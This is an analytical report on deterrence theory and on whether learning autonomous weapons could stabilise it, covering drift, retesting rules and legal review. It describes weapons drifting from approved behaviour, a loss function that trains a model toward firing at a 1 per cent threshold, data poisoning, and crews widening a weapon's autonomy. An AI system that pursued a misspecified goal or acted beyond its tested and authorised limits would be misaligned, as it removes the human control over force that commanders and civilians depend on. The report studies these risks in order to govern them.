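# Can learning autonomous weapons stabilise deterrence?

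## Deterrence and strategic stability

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect punishment or failure. States practised it long before the theory was developed, mostly in the 1950s, when American strategists tried to work out what would keep two nuclear-armed powers from attacking each other. Much of their answer concerned stability, which roughly means that neither side would feel it had to shoot first in a crisis. The same question now arises about autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets after activation without further action by an operator. Some of these weapons acquire their behaviour through training on data. One line of argument holds that learning weapons could make deterrence more stable if they learn only within tested limits, even if a rival's systems drift from what their makers intended. Whether that is right depends on what makes deterrence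 stable.

### Punishment, denial and credibility

A state can deter an attack by threatening to hurt the attacker or to defeat the attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, calls the first punishment and the second denial. The standard example of punishment is nuclear retaliation against the attacker's cities. Denial relies on defences such as mines, air defences and troops that would stop an invasion at the border.

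Either threat works only if the rival finds it credible enough that the risk seems too high to run. Nuclear punishment is hard to threaten credibly against a state that can hit back, because carrying it out would be a disaster for the state that made the threat. The threat is even harder to believe when it protects an ally. Charles de Gaulle, as French president, questioned whether the United States would really "trade New York for Paris". Threats of denial are easier to believe, since a country under invasion has every reason to carry them out. Leaders have tried to make their threats more credible, for example by limiting their own ability to back down.

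### Surviving the first blow

Punishment also requires weapons that survive the enemy's attack. Colby and Gerson (2013), in *Strategic Stability*, recount that two early American writers on the bomb, Bernard Brodie and William Borden, already disagreed about this in 1946. Brodie thought the prospect of retaliation would make a surprise attack pointless. Borden expected the attacker to win by striking the other side's nuclear forces before its cities.

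In the early 1950s the evidence supported Borden. Albert Wohlstetter led a study of air bases for the US Air Force at RAND, an American research organisation. His team found that in a crisis the nuclear bombers would gather at overseas bases within Soviet reach, close together and next to their fuel. He calculated that 120 atomic bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47 bombers sent there. In 1953 the United States had 1,169 atomic weapons to the Soviet Union's 120, but this lead would have mattered little if the bombers had been destroyed on the ground. Deterrence by punishment depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.

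Until it could protect its bombers, the United States planned to use them first. President Eisenhower told his military chiefs that he firmly intended to attack on an alert of actual attack. Strategists saw the problem with this plan when they supposed that Soviet leaders, whose forces were also vulnerable, would reason the same way. The strategists had little or no evidence for this assumption, and later access to archives has not fully corrected that weakness in the theory. Wohlstetter compared the situation to a gun duel in a Western, where whoever draws first may escape unhurt and drawing first is the only way to be fairly sure of surviving.

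The lasting remedy was a force that could survive an attack, with some bombers always in the air, missiles in hardened silos and, above all, submarines. Admiral Arleigh Burke argued that submarines would give leaders time to think in a crisis. His navy stood to gain the money for them, but his reasoning is sound regardless. It also applies to the other side. When senators asked Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, why he welcomed invulnerable Soviet forces, he replied that Soviet leaders would not consider attacking unless they thought they were vulnerable to attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist who did more than anyone to develop this theory, called weapons "good" if they could only hurt people, because they were then useful only for retaliation, and "bad" if they could destroy the rival's striking force, because that gave their owner a reason to attack first.

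### Three kinds of stability

First-strike stability concerns the forces themselves. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines it as a condition in which neither superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis.

Crisis stability is a wider concept than first-strike stability. Glenn Kent, the retired air force general who led that work, explained the difference in a memoir that RAND published in 2008. Whatever the forces look like, a crisis can get out of control because of stress, wrong or ambiguous information, or a mistaken reading of the enemy's intent. He thought that first-strike stability could be quantified and that crisis stability could not. Other writers blur the distinction. Glasser's *Nuclear pre-emption and crisis stability, 1985-1990*, for example, starts by treating crisis instability as incentives to strike first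 in a crisis, which is close to Kent's narrower notion.

Arms-race stability concerns the years between crises. It holds when neither side thinks it must enlarge or improve its forces to avoid falling behind.

The same force can improve one of these kinds of stability and weaken another. Sending missile submarines to sea and moving mobile missiles out of their garrisons makes both harder to destroy, and Kent concluded that putting them on alert in this way early in a crisis improves first-strike stability, though he knew that most people believed the opposite. The popular view has some merit, because an alert also looks like preparation for war. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, thought it likely that the chance of inadvertent war rises in a crisis, when forces stand ready for quick action and each side suspects the other of being about to move. An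 alert can increase both the number of weapons that would survive an attack, which Kent counted, and the number of ways a war might start by mistake, which Schelling considered. It can therefore improve first-strike stability while weakening crisis stability.

Deterrence by denial is not always as harmless as it appears, and missile defences can weaken stability. A thin shield might stop a single missile launched by accident and so keep the accident from becoming a war. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, allowed that some level of defence might do this safely. But they found that a nationwide shield built by one superpower to compete with the other's missiles generally erodes first-strike stability. A shield that a full attack would overwhelm may still stop the few missiles left after a first strike, so the side that has it gains more by striking first.

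Arms-race stability can also conflict with first-strike stability. A treaty that reduces the number of missile submarines slows the race, but fewer weapons will survive an attack unless the navy keeps a larger share of its remaining boats at sea. Kent and colleagues concluded that cutting numbers alone does little for first-strike stability and may reduce it, because the types of weapon and their basing matter more than the total. They also found, but chose not to emphasise, that some kinds of cheating on a treaty could be stabilising. If each side knows that the other has extra missiles but not where they are, it cannot plan to destroy them.

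### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The forces may be only part of the danger if fear can grow by itself. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) illustrates how this might happen with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to, and so on without end. A small initial fear seems bound to grow into a large one. Schelling asked whether this could happen to two people who calculate correctly.

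He first tried writing out a chain of probabilities: that the other man wants to attack, that he thinks I want to, that he thinks I think he wants to. This didn't work, because each term is a new guess that can't be derived from the earlier ones.

So he replaced the chain with one number for each player, known to both. This number, P, is the chance that the player will attack even though he should not, whether from irrationality, a misjudgement of what he wants, or an accident. In his example, each player values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0, and being caught by surprise at −0.5, so both like peace best.

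Suppose that P is 0.2 for both players. If both choose to hold back, each can expect a payoff of 0.64, after allowing for the chance that one of them attacks anyway. A player who attacks instead can expect 0.4, so both hold back. Now suppose that P is 0.8 for both. Holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. If both values are below 0.5, the players hold back and face only the original risk. If either player's value is above 0.5, the other attacks in self-defence, the first foresees this and attacks as well, and war is certain.

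At least for calculating players, then, fear either makes no difference or decides the matter, so the intuition that it multiplies gradually was wrong.

Schelling did find cases in which the fear of surprise attack multiplies. In one, an armed householder confronts an armed burglar. If the householder's finger tightens on the trigger as he gets more frightened, the burglar sees it and his own finger tightens, so the risk climbs although neither has decided to shoot. The case most relevant to machines is a warning system. Radar operators may mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. On a fixed budget, requiring less evidence for an alarm makes missed attacks rarer and false alarms more common. A government that grows more afraid of surprise can order its forces to react on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that they will start a war by mistake,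 even though it has not decided to attack. The rival notices the greater danger and tends to loosen its own criteria. The risk then either settles at a higher level or keeps rising, depending on the parameters.

Both governments would do better with calmer settings, but they would have trouble agreeing on them because the settings lie largely in rules for future decisions, which inspectors cannot see by examining radars and aircraft. Schelling therefore looked for measures that the other side could see. A state could limit its own capacity for surprise attack, or even pay to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault, and argued that if one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

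### The pre-emption threshold

How likely must an attack seem before a calculating leader prefers to strike first? Let striking first cost F, let absorbing the first blow cost S, and let peace cost nothing. Let p be the leader's believed chance that the rival is going to attack. Striking costs F for certain. Waiting costs S with probability p and nothing otherwise, which makes an expected cost of p × S. Striking first therefore looks better when

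p × S > F, that is, when p > F/S.

The ratio F/S is the pre-emption threshold. Set S at 100.

| Cost of striking first (F) | Threshold (F/S) | What the leader must believe |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6 | The chance of attack is above 60 per cent |
| 90 | 0.9 | The chance of attack is above 90 per cent |
| 30 | 0.3 | The chance of attack is above 30 per cent |

F is 90 when most of the rival's weapons would survive a first strike and be used to retaliate, so that going first saves little. F is 30 when a first strike would largely disarm the rival. If a false alarm raises the leader's estimate from 10 to 40 per cent, the leader still waits at F = 90 or F = 60, and there is a chance to discover that the alarm is false. At F = 30 the leader attacks.

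The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. Multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged, so making war more terrible for everyone does not in itself make waiting more attractive. Schelling gave a similar rule in terms of odds, under which attacking makes sense only if P/(1 − P) exceeds the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly waiting. Here, wrongly attacking loses F, because waiting would have brought peace without any loss, and wrongly waiting loses an extra S − F. For F = 60 and S = 100, the threshold is odds of 60 to 40, which is again a probability of 60 per cent.

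The model's easiest assumption to doubt is that a leader loses nothing if peace holds. If a leader expects a quiet end to the crisis to bring some loss L, such as a province or power, the threshold becomes (F − L)/(S − L). With F at 60, S at 100 and L at 20, it falls from 60 per cent to 50. As early as 1959, RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* warned that Soviet leaders might in some circumstances think waiting riskier than striking, even if striking led to millions of Soviet deaths.

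A leader can be wrong about p, F or S, since all three are beliefs. The leader may misread an exercise as preparation for an attack, or trust a plan for a disarming strike that would fail. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* that a state may fear for its future second-strike capability merely because a rival is investing in AI, even for non-nuclear purposes and well before any system is in service. That fear can be enough to make the state take destabilising steps.

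The model also gives the leader a single choice between two options. Real leaders can negotiate, send an envoy, disperse their forces or wait an hour for better information. A concession may lower L, and reassurance may lower p on both sides. In a long crisis, though, even a small daily risk of attack adds up. The value of p also depends partly on how likely the rival thinks it is to be attacked, which brings back Schelling's problem. Leaders under stress may not weigh costs at all. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) models how people decide. The threshold is still useful for a narrower purpose, which is to show how alarmed a leader who does weigh costs can become, given both sides' forces, before preferring to shoot.

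A published measure of the same kind exists. Kent and David Thaler presented an index of first-strike stability in a RAND report of 1989, and Kent restated the formula in his memoir. Each side's cost in a nuclear war is

C = D(own) + 0.3 × (1 − D(rival)),

where D is the share of a country's people, industry and other valued assets that the war destroys. The second term counts damage that a side fails to inflict as a cost to itself, at a discount. The weight of 0.3 was Kent's choice, and the method works with others. Write C1 for the cost of going first and C2 for the cost of going second. The index is then

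(C1/C2 for the United States) × (C1/C2 for the Soviet Union).

Each ratio is one side's F/S. The index runs from 0, where one side could strike first at no cost, to 1, where neither gains anything by going first. Suppose, for example, that whichever side strikes first loses 50 per cent of its valued assets and destroys 80 per cent of the other's. The cost of going first is then 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the cost of going second is 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.95. The ratio is about 0.59 for each side, and the index is about 0.35.

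Kent used the index to compare one set of forces with another and put little weight on its absolute level. Another reason for caution is that the index multiplies the two sides' thresholds, which hides differences between them. Thresholds of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.27, and so do two thresholds of about 0.52, but in the first pair one government is hard to provoke and the other is dangerously easy to provoke.

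### How much the term should cover

People often mean different things by strategic stability. Most narrowly, it is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. More broadly, it is the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers, and most broadly it is, roughly, peaceful relations in general. James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), found that the United States mostly used the narrowest sense. Its 2010 review of nuclear policy used "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times without defining them, and occasionally seemed to use them in a broader sense. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argued that the United States should settle on a current meaning internally before opening a dialogue on the subject with Russia.

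The disagreement over strategic stability is older than the term. In 1958 American and Soviet experts met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attack. The Americans wanted a technical discussion about inspecting weapons. The Soviet side wanted to talk about foreign troops in Europe and nuclear weapons in Germany, which in its view created the tensions that made an attack likely. The talks adjourned after five weeks without any agreement.

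The argument for defining strategic stability broadly is that nuclear war is unlikely to start without an earlier conflict. New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* argues that it would more probably grow out of a regional conflict, so a balance of secure nuclear forces may not stay stable if it allows such conflicts to worsen. A definition confined to nuclear first strikes would miss this serious point. It would also exclude most of what autonomous weapons do, since they will mainly be conventional. But under the broadest definition, which counts any hostility between states as instability, no weapon can be shown to cause or cure it.

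*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) takes a middle position. It treats first-strike stability as the core of strategic stability but extends the concept to escalation, so that in a stable situation war comes only if someone deliberately chooses it. This report similarly defines strategic stability as a situation in which no side feels pressed to strike first or escalate out of fear of what the other will do. The definition covers conventional as well as nuclear forces, but not wars that a government starts for gain. Stability in this sense does not guarantee deterrence. Some Cold War analysts worried that with too much stability, the Soviet Union might feel free to invade Western Europe, confident that no nuclear war would follow.

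## How a weapon learns, and how it drifts

Cold War strategists could count missiles and bombers and assume that each would behave next year much as it had in tests. That assumption is less safe for a weapon that learns its behaviour from training data. Its makers may keep updating its software, or the war may change while the software stays the same. A government that relies on such weapons for deterrence needs to know who can change their behaviour, and how far that behaviour can drift before anyone checks.

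### What makes a weapon autonomous

Governments have not agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A common starting point is *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's policy directive on autonomy in weapons. Under it, a weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets on its own, even if a supervisor could stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general category, such as a model of tank.

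Drones in Ukraine fall close to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Forces News, a British military outlet, describes drones that steer themselves for about the last 500 metres, using machine vision to track the target. If the pilot chose the specific vehicle to hit, the drone is semi-autonomous. The Gaze, a Ukrainian news site, reports on a system that lets the operator set an approximate waypoint several kilometres away, then homes in once its camera has found the target. If the operator chose only a place and a type of vehicle, and the software chose which vehicle to hit, the drone is autonomous under the American definition.

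According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, people routinely confuse these categories. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, suggest asking which functions of a system are autonomous and within what limits, since autonomy in one function does not make the whole system autonomous. This is a better question than whether to call a weapon autonomous.

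An autonomous weapon does not have to learn. The Israeli Harpy, which finds and attacks radars, dates from the late 1980s and relies on simple tracking functions that behave predictably. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the Harpy to distinguish older autonomous weapons from those that depend on modern machine learning, which can fail in ways that are harder to foresee.

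### Four arrangements for learning

A learned model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the label "tank". During training, a program adjusts the parameters to reduce a score called the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired answers on a set of examples. Control over a weapon depends on when this adjustment happens and who approves the result for service.

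| Arrangement | What happens to the model | Who approves a change | How fast behaviour can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | The parameters stay fixed after fielding | Officials approve the weapon once, and there are no later changes to approve | The model stays still, but its results can worsen as fast as conditions change |
| Scheduled retraining | Developers train a new version and release it | The authority that releases the software, version by version | In steps, one at each release |
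| Pooled fleet learning | Weapons send data to a centre, which trains an update for all of them | The central authority, once for the whole fleet | In steps, but in every weapon at about the same time |
| In-service learning | The weapon adjusts its own parameters during operations | Officials approve the learning method and its limits beforehand, and nobody approves each change | Continuously, and differently in each weapon |

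A Ukrainian drone with a guidance module carries a model that does not change between launch and impact. The Gaze describes an onboard model that its makers trained on images of cars, trucks and motorcycles, and Ukrainian officials say that some modules of this general kind are now in thousands of drones. Some drones also adapt during a mission. Euromaidan Press reports more than a hundred missions with software from Swarmer, which lets a group of drones decide which one strikes first and adjust if one fails. This need not involve learning, because a fixed rule is enough to pass a target to the next drone in line.

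Between missions, people can update the model a weapon runs on. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, finds that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets. The models run on cheap chips, and the companies can quickly retrain and replace them as the battlefield changes. Events at the front probably set the pace of this retraining and re-release more than any fixed schedule does. Someone has to load each new version onto the drone, so there is time to test it and reject it, but that time shrinks as updates become more frequent.

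Ukraine has also built much of what pooled learning needs. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the country gave allied governments and companies access to more than two million hours of combat drone footage, and that it adds over five terabytes a day. The defence ministry keeps control of the data while partner companies train their models on it. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, adds that Ukraine had already used the archive to train Delta, its battlefield command system. According to The Insider, Ukrainian military intelligence uses another platform, PRISMA, to plan long-range drone operations and analyse data from earlier missions. Such analysis can improve a flight plan without retraining any model.

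Many companies can train separate models on the Ukrainian archive, and each model will have its own faults. The archive therefore does not by itself create a fleet whose weapons all learn together. A central authority that sent one update to every weapon would spread improvements faster, but it would also spread any training error to the whole force at once.

These accounts are consistent with training on recorded data before launch, and do not justify assuming that fielded weapons learn in service. A drone that destroys itself on impact would gain little from such learning because it has no later mission in which to use it. In-service learning would be more useful in weapons that survive their missions, such as patrol vessels, air defences and reusable aircraft.

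### How behaviour drifts

Drift is a growing gap between how a system behaves and the behaviour that people tested and authorised. It has several causes, which need different remedies.

Two of them are outside the weapon. Let x be an input, such as an image, and y the correct answer for it, such as "enemy vehicle". P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct answer for x. Test results are a good guide to performance only while both distributions stay close to what they were during the tests.

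P(x) changes when the weapon meets different scenes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned from vehicles in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Weather can have the same effect, and developers told The Gaze that their software still reacts differently depending on weather, visibility and electromagnetic interference. Suppose a model is right on 98 per cent of clear images and 70 per cent of foggy ones. If 5 per cent of the test images are foggy, it scores 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.70, or about 97 per cent. In a winter when 60 per cent of images are foggy, the same model scores 0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.70, or about 81 per cent, and its error rate is more than five times as high.

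P(y|x) changes when the same images come to have different correct labels. If 90 per cent of the armoured vehicles of a certain type in a sector belong to the enemy, a model that labels them all hostile is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the defenders then capture many of them and put them to use, so that the enemy's share falls to 40 per cent, the same model is wrong 60 per cent of the time, even though the images look the same. A ceasefire is a more drastic case. If y is whether the weapon may attack, the correct label changes overnight for nearly every image, and nothing in the images shows it.

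A frozen model can therefore drift in both ways, so freezing a weapon's software is not enough to keep its behaviour within what people approved. Engineers can detect foggier images by comparing new inputs with old ones. A change in P(y|x) is harder to detect because they need to learn the correct answers, which in war may mean finding out who was in a burnt-out vehicle. More training data helps with fog if it includes foggy images. After a change in P(y|x), however, old footage carries labels that are now wrong, so a larger archive may only make the model more confident in an outdated answer.

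Training can also give a weapon the wrong goal. Consider an air-defence model whose loss assigns 100 points to a missile that gets through and 1 point to a shot at a harmless aircraft. If q is the probability that an approaching object is a missile, holding fire has an expected loss of 100q and firing has an expected loss of 1 − q. Firing therefore gives the lower expected loss whenever 100q > 1 − q, which means whenever q is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Commanders who thought the two errors equally bad would want the model to fire only above 50 per cent. An early, poorly trained version may behave roughly as its crew expects. Further training improves its score by moving it closer to the 1 per cent threshold, and so further from what the commanders want. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. A similar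 flaw could produce this behaviour if training penalised lost soldiers heavily and needless shots hardly at all.

In this case, the mistake is in the design from the start. It becomes drift when further training pushes the weapon towards the flawed goal, or when a new situation exposes a difference the tests did not reveal. Someone who deliberately feeds false data into the training can produce a similar result.

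Users, finally, can widen a machine's authority without changing its software. A crew may begin by checking every target the software proposes, later check only the doubtful ones, and eventually let the weapon proceed when the radio link fails. Crews have strong incentives to do this. Forces News cites data suggesting that AI control of the last few metres can make even a novice pilot four times as effective. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, June 2025) still gave a sceptical account of Russian and Ukrainian AI drones. But Trench Art, a military newsletter, reports that AI guidance reached short-range drones on a large scale during 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, because it can complete a strike after jamming has cut off the operator. The same jamming also prevents the operator from calling off the strike.

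That may well be a sound military decision. It counts as drift only if the weapon's use goes beyond what it was tested and authorised for, and official language makes this hard to judge. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text is looser. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it permits weapons that engage targets without further input after activation. The Cove, an Australian Army site, lists similar phrases from elsewhere: Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". Under the British and NATO wordings in particular, a commander could describe each new level of human involvement as appropriate.

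### What responsible learning requires

For a weapon to learn responsibly, it must stay within tested limits, and people must be able to review, log and reverse each change and must keep authority over the use of force. These requirements are all familiar from other safety-critical software, but most are harder to meet in war.

Testers have to state the conditions under which their results hold, such as terrain, weather, types of target and length of mission. Something outside the learned model then has to enforce those conditions, since further training could otherwise loosen them. A short fixed program can compare the weapon's position and the time with the limits a commander has set, and block firing outside them. Under U.S. Department of Defense policy, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area must break it off or get further input from an operator.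 But some limits are harder to check. Recognising an ambulance, for example, usually takes another learned model, which can also drift.

Regression tests check whether a new version still handles the cases the old one got right. They are needed because an average score can hide a serious loss. Suppose a test set contains 950 images of tanks and 50 of ambulances. The old version recognises 900 of the tanks and all the ambulances, scoring 95 per cent. The new version scores 97.5 per cent by recognising 940 tanks, but it mislabels 15 ambulances. A separate test on ambulances would have stopped its release.

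The tests also have to cover places where the weapon is not currently fighting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly tuning a model for one setting can make it worse in others, including some it was originally trained on. A Ukrainian model that improves every month on one stretch of the front might be getting worse elsewhere.

The rarer a dangerous error has to be, the more testing a weapon needs. To be 95 per cent confident that the error happens in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without it, because an error with a rate of one in 1,000 would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.999^3,000) of never appearing in that many trials. The old version's record counts for the new one only as far as the two behave alike. A developer who releases an update every day can hardly repeat 3,000 field trials each time, so most of the evidence has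 to come from simulation, which includes only the conditions its builders thought of. This is the main practical conflict between fast learning and tested limits, and better management won't remove it.

Rollback means returning a weapon to the last approved version of its software. Engineers need to keep that version, protect it from tampering and practise restoring it across the force. Rollback reverses a bad update, but it does not help if conditions have changed and the old version no longer suits them. It also can't reach a weapon that has lost its communications link.

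Logs should record which version was running, what it received as input, what it did and what the operator did. A drone that explodes on impact destroys its log, so the data survive only if the drone transmits them first. Jamming may prevent this, and the most informative failures may therefore be the most poorly recorded.

Annett and Giordano propose a model of human authority called synthesised command, or SYNTHComm. It gives machines more freedom to collect and classify intelligence, but requires immediate human evaluation and approval before they designate or engage a target. Designers write the underlying logic, commanders set the mission's limits, and supervisors in the field stay in contact and can override the system. The system must report anomalies early enough for a person to act before they have consequences. An archive keeps the system's decisions and the operators' inputs for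 later review.

Annett and Giordano accept that human approval takes time, but argue that the delay improves judgement about proportionality and collateral harm. That is plausible when there is time to spare, but they offer no experiment to support it. Their model also depends on live contact with the field supervisor, and Ukraine adopted terminal guidance because jamming breaks that contact. They assign people roles in design, command and supervision, but do not make anyone responsible for approving a retrained version, which is the most important decision when a weapon learns.

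### The American rule on retesting

After a weapon's first operational tests, the U.S. Department of Defense directive requires "any further changes to the system" to undergo appropriate verification and testing, so that critical safety features do not degrade. Testers must look for new operating states, or conditions the system can be in, and examine how the weapon behaves in each one, as directed by the Pentagon's head of operational testing. If the way it moves between states changes, they may have to test the whole system again.

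Some changes also need new approval from senior officials. Most autonomous weapons must pass a review by three of these officials before formal development and another before fielding. Certain defensive weapons supervised by operators are exempt, such as those that shoot at incoming missiles during a saturation attack on a crewed ship. A modified weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive gives no numerical test for this. A hundred updates that each seem minor could add up to a very different weapon without a new review, unless reviewers compare each version with the approved one and not only with its predecessor.

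Before fielding a system, officials must also verify that monitoring is in place for changes in the operational environment, data inputs and use. This corresponds fairly well to the kinds of drift that come from the world and from users. The directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. That speed helps with rollback, but it also makes it easier to rush out a poor update.

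The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in urgent cases. The waiver clause does not mention the separate section on testing, so on a plain reading the duty to retest still applies. The directive also has no special rule for learning in service. If every parameter adjustment counts as a change to the system, a weapon that learns continuously would need continuous testing. In practice officials would have to approve a bounded learning process in advance, and the directive does not explain how.

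The retesting rule may not apply to software that recommends targets to a separate weapon either, because the U.S. Department of Defense excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Yet an update to that software can change who gets attacked. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

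A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Annett and Giordano had asked for a review every two or three years. In a letter to the defence secretary a week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could shorten testing and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might provoke such incidents so that allies would restrict American access to bases. He was responding to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", not to a new text. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 version is still the one to use.

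### Legal review of a weapon that keeps learning

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires states that are party to the protocol to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. They must do this when they study, develop, acquire or adopt the weapon. Public evidence of such reviews exists for only a handful of states. The United States is not a party to the protocol but has a longstanding review programme.

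For most weapons, reviewers examine a design that will stay the same. If a weapon selects its own targets, they also have to ask whether it can follow the targeting rules that commanders and crews would otherwise apply, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. And if it learns in service, they would have to foresee everything it might encounter and learn as a result, and whether its behaviour would still be lawful. This is probably impossible for all but the most tightly constrained systems.

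Many lawyers therefore favour repeated reviews after fielding. Article 36 allows these, because the International Committee of the Red Cross and the states known for their reviews count a substantially modified weapon as new. It should not matter whether an engineer or the weapon's own software made the modification. But reviews are meant to prevent unlawful use, and these may come too late. If a weapon learns a new behaviour in March and lawyers examine it in June, it may have fought for three months in a way that nobody had reviewed.

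Repeated reviews can satisfy Article 36 only if each one covers what the weapon does today and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. Reviewers need enough confidence that all of these behaviours are lawful. The range of possible behaviours grows as the interval between reviews gets longer and as the weapon gets more freedom to learn, so the state has to shorten the interval or restrict the learning.

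As a simplified example, suppose a weapon keeps its aim at least 200 metres from civilians, and anything below 150 metres would be unlawful in its intended use. If learning can reduce the minimum distance by at most 5 metres a day, the next review must take place within ten days. If the designers lock the minimum at 200 metres, this particular risk doesn't require a review by a set date. If nobody can say how fast the minimum might shrink, no schedule of reviews is good enough, and the state can't lawfully rely on later checks.

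Whether a weapon needs a new review also depends on what it learns. A weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle is getting better at an approved task, and needs no new review as long as the danger to civilians does not increase. Learning to recognise civilians more reliably is also acceptable. But if a weapon learns to fire closer to civilians than its reviewers assumed, because this destroys more targets, people have to decide again whether the state is taking all feasible precautions.

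Even a well-designed review schedule could fail in the field. Reviewers would need access to the weapons in the middle of a war, as well as specialists who understand the software. Weapons that learn separately may each need a separate review, which seems impractical for a force of thousands. The software could log its own changes and flag those that need legal review, but reviewers would then depend on it to flag the right ones. Retraining and re-releasing the software avoids much of this trouble, because lawyers and testers can examine one fixed version before any unit uses it.

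## The argument that responsible learning stabilises deterrence

A government that tests and fixes each version of its weapons' software before release has made its own forces safer to use. Whether it has also made war less likely depends on the rival, which faces those forces and may be fielding its own. The argument that this practice makes war less likely has seven premises, assembled from claims that different authors make for different purposes. Most of these authors write about AI in nuclear warning and command, and few write about weapons that learn.

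### The seven premises

1. Learning reduces dangerous errors. A weapon whose makers retrain it as conditions change mistakes fewer airliners for missiles than one they leave alone.
2. Learning within limits keeps both threats and restraint credible. The rival still believes that the force will fight if attacked and hold its fire if not.
3. Such systems do not escalate when they meet other systems. Two patrol drones that run into each other at sea do not turn the encounter into a battle.
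4. They do not endanger the rival's second strike, because they cannot find and destroy the submarines and mobile missiles it would use to retaliate.
5. They make conventional attack harder, not cheaper.
6. Rivals can see that the learning is responsible.
7. The benefit survives when a rival's systems drift.

The claim about errors has the most published support. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that automation "used properly" can make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis, citing its safety record in airliners and nuclear power plants. But they mostly mean systems that follow if-then rules written by people, and they thought machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, offer closer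 support because they expect AI to improve early warning and make second-strike forces more resilient "if properly implemented". Both arguments depend heavily on what "properly" means, and the rules for responsible learning are meant to define it.

On credibility, the nearest argument comes from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) worry that a deterrent which changes slowly will fall behind. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, and the class should serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI speeds up a rival's research, the rival might find a way to defeat such forces before they can be modified. The paper proposes constant innovation, which could probably preserve an ability to retaliate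 but might also invite an arms race. This is a case for developing a wider range of weapons, not for letting any of them learn. It also covers only the credibility of the threat, with little on whether a rival would trust the restraint.

Horowitz gives two reasons to expect states to avoid systems that escalate by themselves. Leaders want to keep control of escalation, and militaries want weapons that work. These reasons explain why a state would try to build systems that avoid this, but they do not show that it would succeed. He also doubts that AI surveillance will soon make a disarming strike practical, since mobile launchers can move before the missiles aimed at them arrive.

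In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), James Johnson partly accepts the claim about conventional attack. He allows that autonomous weapons may make a state's deterrent threats more credible when only that state has them. But when both sides have them, each may use them for cheap probing attacks, too small to provoke a serious response. This is a problem for the optimistic argument, because the benefit may disappear once both sides have the weapons, however carefully they train them.

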